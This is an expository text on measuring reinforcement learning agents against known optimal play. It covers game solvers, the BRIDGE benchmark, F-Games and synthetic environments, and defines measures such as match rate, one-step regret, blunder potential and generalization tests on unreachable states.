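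MoHex evaluates a position only as a win or a loss, so Boige and colleagues call it a "weak oracle" and Pons's solver a "strong" one. This distinction is separate from the one between weak and strong solutions, since MoHex can evaluate any 7×7 position, as a strong solution requires. But it can't tell a quick win from a slow one. When it plays against an agent from a lost position, it chooses its moves arbitrarily, so it may be an easier opponent there than one that holds out as long as possible.

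For chess, exact answers exist only near the end of the game. Endgame tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. Programmers build them backward from finished positions, much as Böck did. Some store only the result, while others also store a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. Researchers can use tablebases to grade an agent's endgames perfectly, but not the opening or middlegame decisions that led to them.

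### Listing every state of a benchmark

The same approach can work for a video game if the experimenter keeps the game short enough. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a collection built from 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small grid puzzles from MiniGrid. A program worked through every reachable state in each one and recorded the reward and next state for every action in a table. From this table, a computer can calculate the exact value of every action in every state.

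Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as a massive engineering challenge. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. Even so, the largest have tens of millions of states. An optimal policy for one of these Atari tasks may be optimal only for the first part of the original game.

They trained PPO on all 155 tasks and checked whether it found an optimal policy within 5 million steps. They also tested a much simpler rule, which always chooses the action with the highest value under the random policy. That value is the average return when an agent takes the action and then plays completely at random.

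| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple rule was optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| The simple rule was not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

Random play can reveal the best action, as it does in the five-cell column described earlier. If an agent moves down from the middle cell and then chooses every later move by coin toss, its average discounted return is about 0.60. If it moves up first, the average is about 0.15. Moving down is better whether the agent plays well or randomly afterwards.

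The rule fails when a large reward depends on a long run of correct moves. For example, a player might have to choose between one point now and ten points for getting ten more binary decisions all right. A random player gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so the second option is worth only about 0.01 points under random play. A player following the rule would therefore take the one point, even though correct play would earn ten.

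The result suggests that about two-thirds of these benchmark tasks don't require this kind of precise planning. PPO solved 77% of the tasks where the simple rule was optimal, but only 29% of the others. A perfect score on a task in the first group is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan far ahead. Those tasks still aren't trivial, since PPO failed on 24 of them and an agent without the table has to estimate the values from experience, though this is often feasible. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote an algorithm that estimates the values by playing many random games, and it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the tasks.

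They then generalized the rule into what they call the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent has to search before random play is good enough to compare the positions it reaches. It matched the actual performance of PPO and DQN more closely than earlier theoretical estimates of difficulty did. The researchers needed exact values to find out which tasks had the property, so ordinary benchmark scores would not have been enough.

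BRIDGE doesn't measure generalization, though. Every task is deterministic and has a single starting state, so an agent can solve it by learning one sequence of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues chose such tasks partly to avoid accounting for how neural networks generalize, which is poorly understood. They also argue that these tasks keep many of the difficulties of tasks with randomness, and that many popular benchmarks are nearly deterministic anyway. The Atari games, for example, are deterministic after a random choice among 30 starting states.

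For the same reason, "optimal" in the table above means only that a policy earns the highest possible return from the starting state. The stored values also cover states that the policy never visits and could be used to test its decisions there, but PPO's 95 successes don't test those decisions.

### Choosing the answer first

An experimenter can also avoid solving a task by deciding on the solution before building it. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, do this with F-Games, which are randomly generated game trees. The older method is to give each final position a random result and work backward. But as such trees get deeper, the value of the starting position settles on the same result almost every time, which makes them a poor test. F-Games start at the other end:

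1. Choose the value of the starting position, such as a win for the player to move.
2. Pick one of the available moves at random and make it keep that value. If the player to move is winning, this move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. Give the other moves random values, but none better than the value of the position.
4. Repeat this for every new position until the game reaches its maximum length.

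A drawn position therefore always has a drawing move, and its other moves may draw or lose but can't win. In a lost position, every move loses. The generator assigns the value of every position, so the experimenter doesn't need a solver. The experimenter can set the length of the game and the number of moves available each turn, and can change the distribution of values to make the tree harder to search.

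In their 2026 experiments, Boige and colleagues used trees of three shapes: 20 turns with 2 moves each, 10 turns with 5, and 5 turns with 20. Wins, draws and losses were equally likely wherever the rules allowed all three. So in a winning position, each move other than the guaranteed one has a one in three chance of winning too. A random choice is right about 67% of the time with two moves but only 37% with twenty, so the same share of correct moves would indicate very different levels of skill in the two trees.

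We can't learn much from F-Games about how an agent uses patterns on a board, because the games have no board and the network receives only the list of moves played so far. The value of one position also only loosely predicts the values of neighboring positions, so an agent that does badly in new positions may still have learned almost everything it could.

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) applies the idea to continuous control, where states and actions are lists of numbers instead of board positions and moves. It takes a neural network with fixed random weights and defines it as the optimal policy, so the network's output is the correct action for any state. The agent can't see the network and has to learn to match it from rewards.

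All the numbers lie between 0 and 1. If d is the average distance between the agent's action and the correct one, the basic reward for a step is

$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 4d)$$

Suppose the correct action is (0.2, 0.9) and the agent chooses (0.3, 0.8). Each number is off by 0.1, so the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero if the numbers are off by 0.25 or more on average. A separate fixed rule combines the state and action to produce the next state, and folds any number that would leave the range back into it.

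The fixed network is optimal because matching it earns the full reward of 1 in every state. An action's one-step regret is simply the reward it misses immediately, 1 − r, because the agent can still earn the maximum on every later step whatever it does now. The experimenter can separately change the number of states and action dimensions, the complexity of the hidden network, or how often the agent receives its accumulated reward. The experimenter can also test the agent on states outside the training range, because the network gives an action for those too.

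The bottom of the scale is less exact. Pleiss and colleagues chose the cutoff so that an agent that always answers 0.5 would score zero, since its average distance from the correct action is 0.25. But the cutoff applies at each step, and on some steps 0.5 is closer than average to the correct action. If the correct actions are spread evenly, this agent would score about 12 out of 100 with the default four action numbers, and 25 with only one. A low score is therefore evidence of learning only if it is higher than the score a constant answer would get.

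A more serious limitation is that, in the basic version, the action with the best immediate reward is always the best in the long run, so an agent never has to give up reward now to gain more later. The experimenter can make the task harder by giving the reward only every few steps, which obscures which action earned it, or by ending the episode after a poor action, so that a mistake also loses the rewards from later steps. But the correct action is still the one that matches the network, and the task remains closer to copying a hidden function than to planning a route.

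Within those limits, the separate settings are useful. PPO handled long gaps between rewards better than SAC and TD3, two other common algorithms. TD3 did very well in simple environments but got worse fastest as the number of dimensions grew. Pleiss and colleagues present these results as a check that the environments work as intended, not as discoveries about the algorithms.

### Small games and regular games

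A task usually has a known optimal policy because it is small, because its structure is unusually regular, or because someone designed it to have one. Any of these could make an agent's results a poor guide to how well it would do on other tasks.

Nim can be as large as an experimenter likes, but its structure is extreme. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some. Zhou and Riis study Nim because they expect neural networks to find this feature hard to learn. Failure at Nim is good evidence of that difficulty, but not of a general inability to choose good moves. They also examine chess positions where a similar difficulty arises, which helps to show that it isn't confined to Nim.

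Connect Four and Hex are less open to this criticism because people play them for their own sake, and neither has a simple formula for the best move. Their weakness is that they are small, so Boige and colleagues repeated part of their study on Othello and 9×9 Go, where they had no practical oracle and could only compare agents by having them play matches.

BRIDGE uses tasks that researchers already train agents on, rather than tasks chosen for their convenient mathematics, but its episodes are shortened and involve no chance. Experimenters can generate as many tasks as they need from the two synthetic families, but those tasks have an artificial structure. Boige and colleagues state that they don't claim F-Games represent real games accurately. In the original version, every game has the same length and every position has the same number of moves. In 2026 they added a 5% chance of ending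 early at each position to vary the length. Pleiss and colleagues designed their environments to study basic learning behavior, and say that the environments don't reproduce sudden jumps or severe bottlenecks like those in some real systems.

These weaknesses differ enough that combining tasks helps. If one training method makes better decisions than another in Connect Four, Hex and F-Games, a quirk of board geometry or of random trees is unlikely to explain the result. The result could still depend on something the tasks share. None of the tasks described here has hidden information or chance events after the start, so even a consistent result across all of them would be limited evidence about poker or driving.

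## How the measures are defined

An oracle evaluates one position at a time, so researchers combine thousands of evaluations into a few numbers. Different ways of combining them can rank the same two agents differently. In the two-player examples here, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 for the player whose turn it is.

### Single moves

The simplest measure is the **oracle-match rate**, the share of an agent's moves that lie in the optimal move set. If the agent chooses move $a_i$ in test position $s_i$, and $A^*(s_i)$ is the set of optimal moves there, then over N positions

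$$\text{Match} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in A^*(s_i)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for an optimal move and 0 for any other, so the match rate ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent faces three Nim positions. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which is the only winning move. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, it takes one counter from the heap of 7, which is one of three winning moves. With heaps of 1 and 2, it takes the whole heap of 2, which lets the opponent take the last counter and win. Two of its three moves are optimal, so its match rate is 2/3.

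The match rate doesn't depend on how much a mistake costs. **One-step regret** does:

$$\rho(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The measure for an action is the value of the position minus the value of that action, assuming perfect play afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. In a game with draws, it is 1 when the action turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and 2, the maximum, when it turns a win into a loss. In a single-agent task, the maximum depends on the rewards.

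Suppose two agents each face ten won positions. One turns two of the wins into draws, and the other turns one win into a loss. Their match rates are 80% and 90%, but both have an average regret of 0.2. In games without draws, such as Nim, Hex and the attacker-defender game, every mistake has a regret of 2, so average regret is twice the share of wrong moves and gives no information beyond the match rate.

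### Value estimates

Many agents also estimate how good each position is. The **value error** is the average distance between those estimates and the true values. Boige and colleagues define it as

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| V^*(s_i) - V(s_i) \right|$$

where V is the agent's estimate and MAE stands for mean absolute error. If the estimates stay between −1 and 1, the error runs from 0 to 2. For three positions with true values of 1, 0 and −1 and estimates of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.9, the errors are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.2.

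Some researchers square each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) does this for a game small enough to list every position. The maximum squared error is 4, and when the true value is a win or a loss, a squared error above 1 means the agent predicts the wrong winner.

Choosing the best move depends on whether an agent's value estimates put the available moves in the right order, which value error does not measure. Boige and colleagues point out that an agent whose estimates were all wrong by the same amount would look inaccurate but could still choose the best move every time.

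The values of a win, a draw and a loss are at least 1 apart, so an agent that looks one move ahead can't choose a wrong move if all its estimates are off by less than 0.5. An agent that is off by 0.4 everywhere has a value error of 0.4 and makes no mistakes. Another agent might be exact in 95% of positions and off by 2 in the rest. Its value error is only 0.1, but it mistakes some lost positions for won ones and may choose moves that lead to them. The AlphaZero agent in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* played its small game optimally even though many of its estimates were badly wrong, mostly in positions it had seldom or never visited in training.

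### Continuous actions

When an action is a list of numbers, an agent will almost never produce exactly the right ones, and every agent's match rate would be close to zero. A grader can measure the **distance between actions** instead. For n numbers between 0 and 1, Pleiss and colleagues use

$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |a_j - a_j^*|$$

where $a^*$ is the correct action. The range is 0 to 1. An agent that answers (0.3, 0.8) when the correct action is (0.2, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.9.

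Pleiss and colleagues use the similarity for the final test because the training reward doesn't distinguish a poor action from a terrible one. Average distances of 0.3 and 0.8 both give a reward of zero, but their similarities are 0.7 and 0.2.

A similarity of 0.7 is a weak score. If the correct actions are spread evenly over the range, an agent that always answers 0.5 averages 0.75, and one that answers at random averages about 0.67.

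Distance from the optimal action can be a poor substitute for regret in environments that weren't designed around that distance. A small steering error beside a wall may lead to more regret than a large one on an empty road. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the action halfway between the two is fairly close to both but causes a crash.

### Games against a perfect opponent

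A researcher can also let the agent play complete games against the solver. Boige and colleagues start these games from fixed lists of openings: 406 Connect Four positions with four discs on the board, and 128 Hex positions with two stones. The **error rate** is the share of games in which the agent gets a worse result than the game value of the opening:

$$\text{Error rate} = \frac{\text{games with a result below the opening's value}}{\text{games played}}$$

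If an agent plays 100 games from won openings and wins 80, draws 12 and loses 8, its error rate is 20%. The minimum error rate is 0% and the maximum is 100%, though the maximum can be lower for some sets of openings. In half of the 128 Hex positions, the player to move is already lost, so losing from them doesn't count as an error. An agent that lost from every won position would therefore have an error rate of only 50% on the full list.

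The **blunder rate** counts only the moves that turn a guaranteed win straight into a guaranteed loss. A perfect opponent never gives the win back, so this can happen at most once per game, and the rate also lies between 0 and 1. If five of the eight losses above each came from a single move and the other three passed through a drawn position first, the blunder rate is 5%.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) use "blunder" more broadly in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, their study of how people play chess endgames. They count any move that worsens the game value, including one that turns a win into a draw.

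The error rate is a stricter test than average regret, because one mistake is enough to spoil a game. But it covers only the positions reached from the chosen openings. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. An agent would be a champion if it had an error rate of zero from the starting position against every possible opponent. An expert needs a match rate of 100% over all legal positions.

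### Following a game move by move

Kong and colleagues grade each move in a complete game and report three more measures along with the match rate:

- **First wrong move:** the number of the first move outside the optimal set, counting the opening move as 0. In a game of T moves it lies between 0 and T − 1, and a game without mistakes has no value at all.
- **Longest correct run:** the largest number of optimal moves in a row, from 0 to T.
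- **Share of flawless games:** the number of games without a single wrong move, divided by the number of games, from 0 to 1.

One example is a 39-move game of Connect Four that an AlphaZero-style agent played against itself. The solver marked eight moves as wrong, so the match rate is 31/39, or 79%. The opening move was one of the eight, so the first wrong move is move 0. The longest correct run is the last 17 moves, and the game doesn't count as flawless.

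The average move number of an agent's first mistake can fall as the agent improves, because the average excludes flawless games. Suppose an agent makes its first mistake on move 2 in half of its games and on move 20 in the other half, for an average of 11. After more training, it still makes its first mistake on move 2 in half of its games but plays the others perfectly. The average falls to 2, although the agent makes fewer mistakes. Reports that use this average therefore need to include the share of flawless games alongside it.

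The longest run depends on the length of the game. A flawless game of ten moves has a longest run of 10, compared with 17 in the Connect Four game with eight errors.

The share of flawless games is usually much lower than the match rate. An agent that is right on 95% of moves makes 20 moves without a mistake in only about 36% of games, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To play 95% of those games flawlessly, it would need to be right on about 99.7% of moves.

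This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. They may not be, so the match rate alone doesn't determine how often an agent plays a flawless game. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every 20-move game has a match rate of 95% and no flawless games. An agent that plays 19 out of 20 such games perfectly and gets every move of the other one wrong has the same match rate, but 95% of its games are flawless.

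### How regret adds up to missed reward

In a single-agent task, the one-step regrets along an agent's path add up exactly to the reward it missed. The proof takes a few lines if there is no chance or discounting. In state $s_t$ the agent takes an action, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$. The value of that action is $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so its regret is

$$\rho_t = V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

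When we add the regrets for every step, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Once the episode has ended, there is nothing left to collect and the final value is 0. What remains is

$$\sum_t \rho_t = V^*(s_0) - \sum_t r_t$$

The right-hand side is the best possible return minus the actual return.

With chance events or a policy that sometimes acts at random, the same equation holds on average:

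$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right) \right]$$

Here $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the average return of the agent's policy π. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) proves this equation and calls it the "shortfall decomposition". *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a general version that compares any two policies, and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

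If the designers discount rewards, the regret at step t is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Suppose an agent in the column of five cells, with γ = 0.9, starts in the lower cell, moves up twice and then moves down three times. The first move has a regret of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The second has a regret of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, which discounting reduces to 0.1539. The last three moves are optimal, so the total is 0.3439. The agent collects its point on the fifth move, for a return of $0.9^4 = 0.6561$, which is also 0.3439 below the optimal return of 1.

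This equation takes its values from optimal play and its states from the agent's own path. Regrets measured in other states, such as randomly chosen positions, don't add up to the agent's score in any episode.

The equation also applies during training, when regret isn't always a sign of poor judgment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* points out that an agent may deliberately choose a worse action to gain information, possibly several steps later. A grader should therefore turn off any deliberate exploration before measuring what an agent has learned.

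### How mistakes add up in a game

In a two-player game, the opponent's mistakes matter as well. If the game is deterministic and one player's gain is the other's loss, we can follow the game value from the agent's side. Each of the agent's moves either keeps the value or lowers it, and each of the opponent's moves either keeps it or raises it. When the game ends, the value is the result. So

$$\text{Result} = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{\text{agent's moves}} \rho + \sum_{\text{opponent's moves}} \rho$$

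Suppose an agent starts in a won position and makes a move that loses by force, and the opponent then makes a mistake that gives the win back. If neither side makes another mistake, the result is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The game counts as a win, just like a game with no mistakes, even though each player made one.

The Connect Four game from Kong and colleagues is a longer example. Five of its 39 moves changed the game value:

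| Move | Player | Value for the first player | Value lost by the mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Won to lost | 2 |
| 10 | Second | Lost to drawn | 1 |
| 11 | First | Drawn to lost | 1 |
| 14 | Second | Lost to drawn | 1 |
| 22 | Second | Drawn to won | 1 |

Each player gave up 3 points of value, so the result is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The first player won, as a perfect first player would have, but was in a lost position twice during the game. In 60 games played by the trained agents, Kong and colleagues counted 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, and that player went on to win from 117 (14%) of them.

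Against a perfect opponent, the last term in the formula is zero, and the result depends only on the starting value and the agent's own mistakes. Against a weaker opponent, an agent can get a better average result if it makes fewer mistakes or if the opponent makes more, and the agent may have some influence on how many the opponent makes. Anderson and colleagues mention a softer definition of a blunder that would cover this influence, under which an agent blunders if it chooses a drawn position that is easy for the opponent when a more difficult one was available. They used only the game value in their own study. One-step regret also uses only the game value, so it is zero for both moves.

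In games with dice or cards, the formula needs another term for luck, which averages zero over many games but can be large in a single game.

### Does regret change the ranking?

If two agents play the same single-agent tasks from the same starting states, average regret along their paths gives the same ranking as average reward. The best possible return is the same for both agents, so each extra point of reward lowers regret by one point. A researcher who only wants to know which agent did better on a fixed set of tasks doesn't need an oracle.

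The oracle gives regret a fixed zero point, so an agent with no regret is optimal rather than just better than other agents. It also shows which moves lost reward, and it can evaluate states that neither agent would reach on its own.

Dividing each score by the best possible score is another common way to get an absolute scale, but this can change the ranking. Take two tasks with maximum scores of 10 and 40:

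| | Score on the first task (maximum 10) | Score on the second task (maximum 40) | Average score | Average regret | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 50% |
| Agent B | 4 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 45% |

Agent B is ahead by 4 points in both average score and average regret, but agent A is ahead when the scores are divided by the maximum. The raw average gives every point the same weight, so the second task can affect it more. Dividing by the maximum first gives both tasks the same weight. This is often sensible, since a game's designer usually chooses the number of points arbitrarily, but the choice of weighting depends on what one values, and knowing the optimal policy doesn't settle that choice.

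Shares of the maximum also depend on where the scale starts. If the first task gave every agent 10 extra points for taking part, the task's maximum would be 20 and the scores would be 18 and 14. The average shares would become 55% for agent A and 60% for agent B, which reverses the order again although neither agent plays differently. Regret would stay the same, because the bonus raises the maximum and each score equally.

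One remedy is to measure from the score of random play on the same task:

$$\text{Normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{maximum} - \text{random score}}$$

The bonus now cancels out. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is the same as random play, and a negative score is worse than random. The score can still be unstable if random play is close to the maximum, because the denominator is then very small.

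### Several right moves and slow wins

A match rate is reliable only if the answer key lists every optimal move. The Nim position with heaps of 3, 5 and 7 has three winning moves. If the key lists only one, an agent that chooses evenly among the three will be marked wrong two times in three, although it always wins. A grader can avoid this by calculating the regret of the chosen move and accepting any move with zero regret.

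A key can also be too strict because the oracle scores faster wins higher. Kong and colleagues accept only the Connect Four solver's highest-scoring moves, but three of the eight moves marked wrong in their example game didn't change the game value. Two lost faster than necessary from a position that was already lost, and the third won more slowly than it could have. Grading by result alone would raise the match rate from 79% to 87% (34/39). Match rates are therefore not comparable between oracles that score speed and oracles that don't.

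But speed sometimes matters. The agent that moves back and forth forever in the undiscounted five-cell column has a match rate of 100% and no regret, yet it never collects the point. Its regrets don't add up to the missed reward because the episode never ends and the value it could still collect never reaches zero. The same can happen in a chess endgame if a player keeps a winning position without making progress. It can't happen in Connect Four or Chomp, where every move brings the end of the game closer.

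### Positions where no move is wrong

Every move in a lost position keeps the game value, so if the oracle gives only the outcome of the game, even random play matches it 100% of the time in these positions. Counting these moves as correct can produce absurd scores.

Zhou and Riis describe a Nim board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. With 100 heaps of 1, the first player can win only by taking the whole heap of 2. Suppose an agent takes one counter from that heap instead. This leaves 101 heaps of 1, so the players take one each in turn and the opponent takes the last. The agent makes 51 moves, and only the first is a mistake, because it makes the rest from lost positions. Its match rate is 50/51, or 98%, even though the move it got wrong was the only one that could affect the result.

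Kong and colleagues don't grade moves in lost Chomp positions, because counting them all as correct would inflate the match rate. In 60 games on a 10×11 board, their ordinary AlphaZero agent found a winning move in 484 of the 1,021 positions that had one, a match rate of 47%. Counting the games' 484 lost positions as correct would have raised the rate to 64%. In Connect Four, the solver ranks slower defeats above faster ones, so they could grade moves in lost positions too.

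Anderson and colleagues also leave out lost positions and positions where every move keeps a win or a draw, which still leaves them with millions of decisions. However, agents that play their own games are then graded on different numbers of moves. On the Nim board, the agent that made a wrong move at the start has only one graded move and a match rate of zero. Giving all agents the same fixed list of positions avoids this.

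### What random play would score

Even when a position has both right and wrong moves, an agent may find a right one by luck. Anderson and colleagues measure this with what they call the blunder potential of a position:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{number of moves that worsen the game value}}{\text{number of legal moves}}$$

The chance that a random move is a mistake is β, so random play has an expected match rate of 1 − β. On an empty 10×11 Chomp board, only one of the 110 possible moves wins, so random play finds it less than 1% of the time. In a position with ten legal moves and one mistake, random play is right 90% of the time.

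Blunder potential has a large effect on strong human players too. Anderson and colleagues used endgame tablebases to grade moves in positions with at most six pieces. They had 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They found that a simple formula fits both groups fairly well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular bad one, the expected share of mistakes is

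$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these mistake rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The amateurs' mistake rate varies by a factor of about 50 while c stays the same. The tournament players make more mistakes at a blunder potential of 0.9 than the amateurs do at 0.5. In the recorded games, too, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made mistakes more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Comparing two players' raw mistake rates on different sets of positions can therefore rank the weaker player higher.

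For an agent, a simple correction is to measure how much of the distance between random and perfect play it has covered:

$$\text{Corrected match rate} = \frac{\text{match rate} - \text{random match rate}}{1 - \text{random match rate}}$$

In the won positions of the F-Games, random play has a match rate of about 67% when there are two moves per turn and about 37% when there are twenty. An agent with a match rate of 80% has therefore closed 40% of the gap between random play and a perfect match rate with two moves per turn, and 68% with twenty.

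This correction doesn't make all positions equally hard. Two positions with the same blunder potential can differ greatly in difficulty if the right move is obvious in one and looks terrible in the other. Anderson and colleagues found a few common endgame positions in which higher-rated players made mistakes more often than lower-rated ones. Correcting for the random score removes the credit an agent would get for guessing, but the result still depends on which positions the researcher chose.

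## Choosing the positions and opponents to test on

An oracle can grade a move in any position, but researchers still have to choose which positions to test. An agent that matches the oracle on 95% of moves in positions from its own games plays well in the situations it usually gets into. The same match rate in positions it could never have met during training would be much stronger evidence of generalization. Kirk and colleagues describe generalization as a class of problems, one for each choice of training and test conditions. They doubt that any method can improve performance on all of them, since a change that helps in some new situations may hurt in others.

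### Visited, reachable and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues proposed three categories in 2018, based on how a trained agent could come to be in a state:

- **On-policy** states are the ones the agent meets when it starts normally and follows its own policy.
- **Off-policy** states are the ones that some other policy could reach from the same starting states, but the agent's own policy doesn't.
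- **Unreachable** states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy can reach them from the starting states used in training.

An agent does well on a category if it meets two conditions in every state:

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Here $\hat v$ is the agent's estimate of the state's value, $v_\pi$ is the return its policy earns from that state, $v^*$ is the optimal value, and δ and β are small tolerances. The agent's estimate must be close to the return it earns, and that return must be close to optimal. For off-policy and unreachable states, the same conditions apply to every available action.

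Testing on unreachable states matters because an agent can do well in every reachable state without generalizing. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each state can learn the right value for every reachable state if it explores for long enough. It will then pass any test on those states, but its table will have nothing useful for states it has never visited.

A position's category depends on the starting states. Every legal Connect Four position is reachable from the empty board, so if training starts there, a test on random legal positions includes only reachable ones. In Nim, a tester can make an unreachable position by adding a heap, because players can only remove counters.

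### Small changes to a video game

Witty and colleagues tried this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it covers each of the 88 line segments. Touching one of the five enemies ends the episode. The researchers trained a DQN agent from one fixed start for about 50 million actions.

To put the agent in off-policy states, the researchers handed it control partway through games started by human players or other trained agents, or after 10 or 20 random actions. Creating unreachable states required changing the game itself, so they wrote their own version. Before an episode began, they removed some enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments, or moved the player.

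Agents did worst when the researchers filled in segments or moved the player, and they often stood still and ended the episode without covering any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level. Errors in the agent's value estimates were small and balanced around zero from the normal start, but the estimates were always too high in off-policy and unreachable states.

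The researchers had no oracle for Amidar, so they couldn't tell directly whether a changed game was simply harder. As a substitute, they trained new agents on each change and compared their rewards with the original agent's reward in the normal game:

| Change to the game | Reward of an agent trained with the change, as a share of the normal reward |
|---|---|
| Added line segment | 94% |
| Moved player | 90% |
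| Filled segments | 77% |
| Moved enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |

An agent can evidently do well with filled segments or a moved player, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the original agent's failures there. The 14% is less useful because it probably reflects a failed training run rather than a low ceiling, since removing enemies should make the game easier. With an oracle, the researchers could have measured the ceiling without training anything.

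More varied training helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions did better than the original in every condition, and earned almost twice the original's reward from human starts and in the changed games. But training until the reward stopped rising made generalization slightly worse.

More recent agents have similar problems. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. To check that the changes were harmless, they had about 130 volunteers practice one game each, then play the original and a changed version. The volunteers' average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, a method that trains on many copies of a game at once, lost more than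 half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other standard agents did even worse.

The researchers chose those 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail. The comparison with people still rules out the explanation that the new versions were too hard.

### Perfect play on a familiar path

An agent can also choose the right action everywhere it normally goes by following a rule that fails as soon as it leaves its usual path. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It can remember what it has seen.

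An agent may learn to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It then no longer needs to remember the signal, because its position indicates the color. Every move is optimal, so testing only on these paths would give a 100% match rate with the optimal policy. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. The average return of agents trained with PPO fell because they could no longer choose the correct goal.

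The agent could have made the same detours without the ice, so this is a test on off-policy states. Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalization" for the ability to pass such a test. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this ability from generalization to environments with different rewards, observations or rules.

Habits of this kind can also affect unreachable states. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the center. Each of four training levels had its own background color and started the agent at a different end of the cross. On the best path, the agent could choose the right move from the color alone. PPO learned all four levels perfectly but failed when the background was white. Agents that also trained from the other ends of the cross did better on white,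 since the color no longer predicted the move.

The same researchers then used a larger grid, Four Rooms, where they could calculate every optimal value. They trained DQN agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others. They counted a layout as unreachable if no training layout had the same doorways and goal, so a layout that differed only in the agent's starting point didn't count as new.

Adding some random moves to the training data slightly improved performance on new layouts but raised the average value error over all the states in the training layouts. The training reward hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have missed both effects.

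Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that the extra states helped but the inaccurate values hurt, so they had the agent explore for a random number of steps at the start of each episode and trained it only on the steps that followed. This lowered the value error and improved results on new layouts. Another method explored more of the possible states and actions, but had a larger value error and did worse on new layouts. The comparison used 20 random seeds, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate the effect of wider coverage from that of more accurate values.

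### One policy for training and testing

If a test changes which action is best, a bad result may not be due to a flaw in the agent. Irpan and Song (2019) propose in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a single policy should be optimal in all the training and test tasks.

The main example is a simulated robot whose tasks differ in gravity or friction. The robot observes only the current positions and speeds of its joints, so the same observation can require different actions in different tasks. No policy without memory can be optimal in all of them.

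The column of five cells from the beginning gives a simple example. Suppose the two controls are swapped in half of the episodes, and the agent starts in the middle and can't see whether they are swapped. An agent with memory can find out by trying one control. If it moves down, it reaches the goal on the next move and earns 0.9. If it moves up, it needs three more moves and earns only 0.729. Its average is 0.8145, which is the best any agent can do without knowing in advance whether the controls are swapped. An oracle that does know always earns 0.9, so the agent's average regret against the oracle is 0.0855.

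Irpan and Song's remedy is to give the policy whatever information it needs to choose the best action. A designer can add the hidden setting to the observation, or let the agent remember enough of the past to work it out. In the column, only the first option would reduce the regret to zero, because an agent that has to experiment will sometimes lose time.

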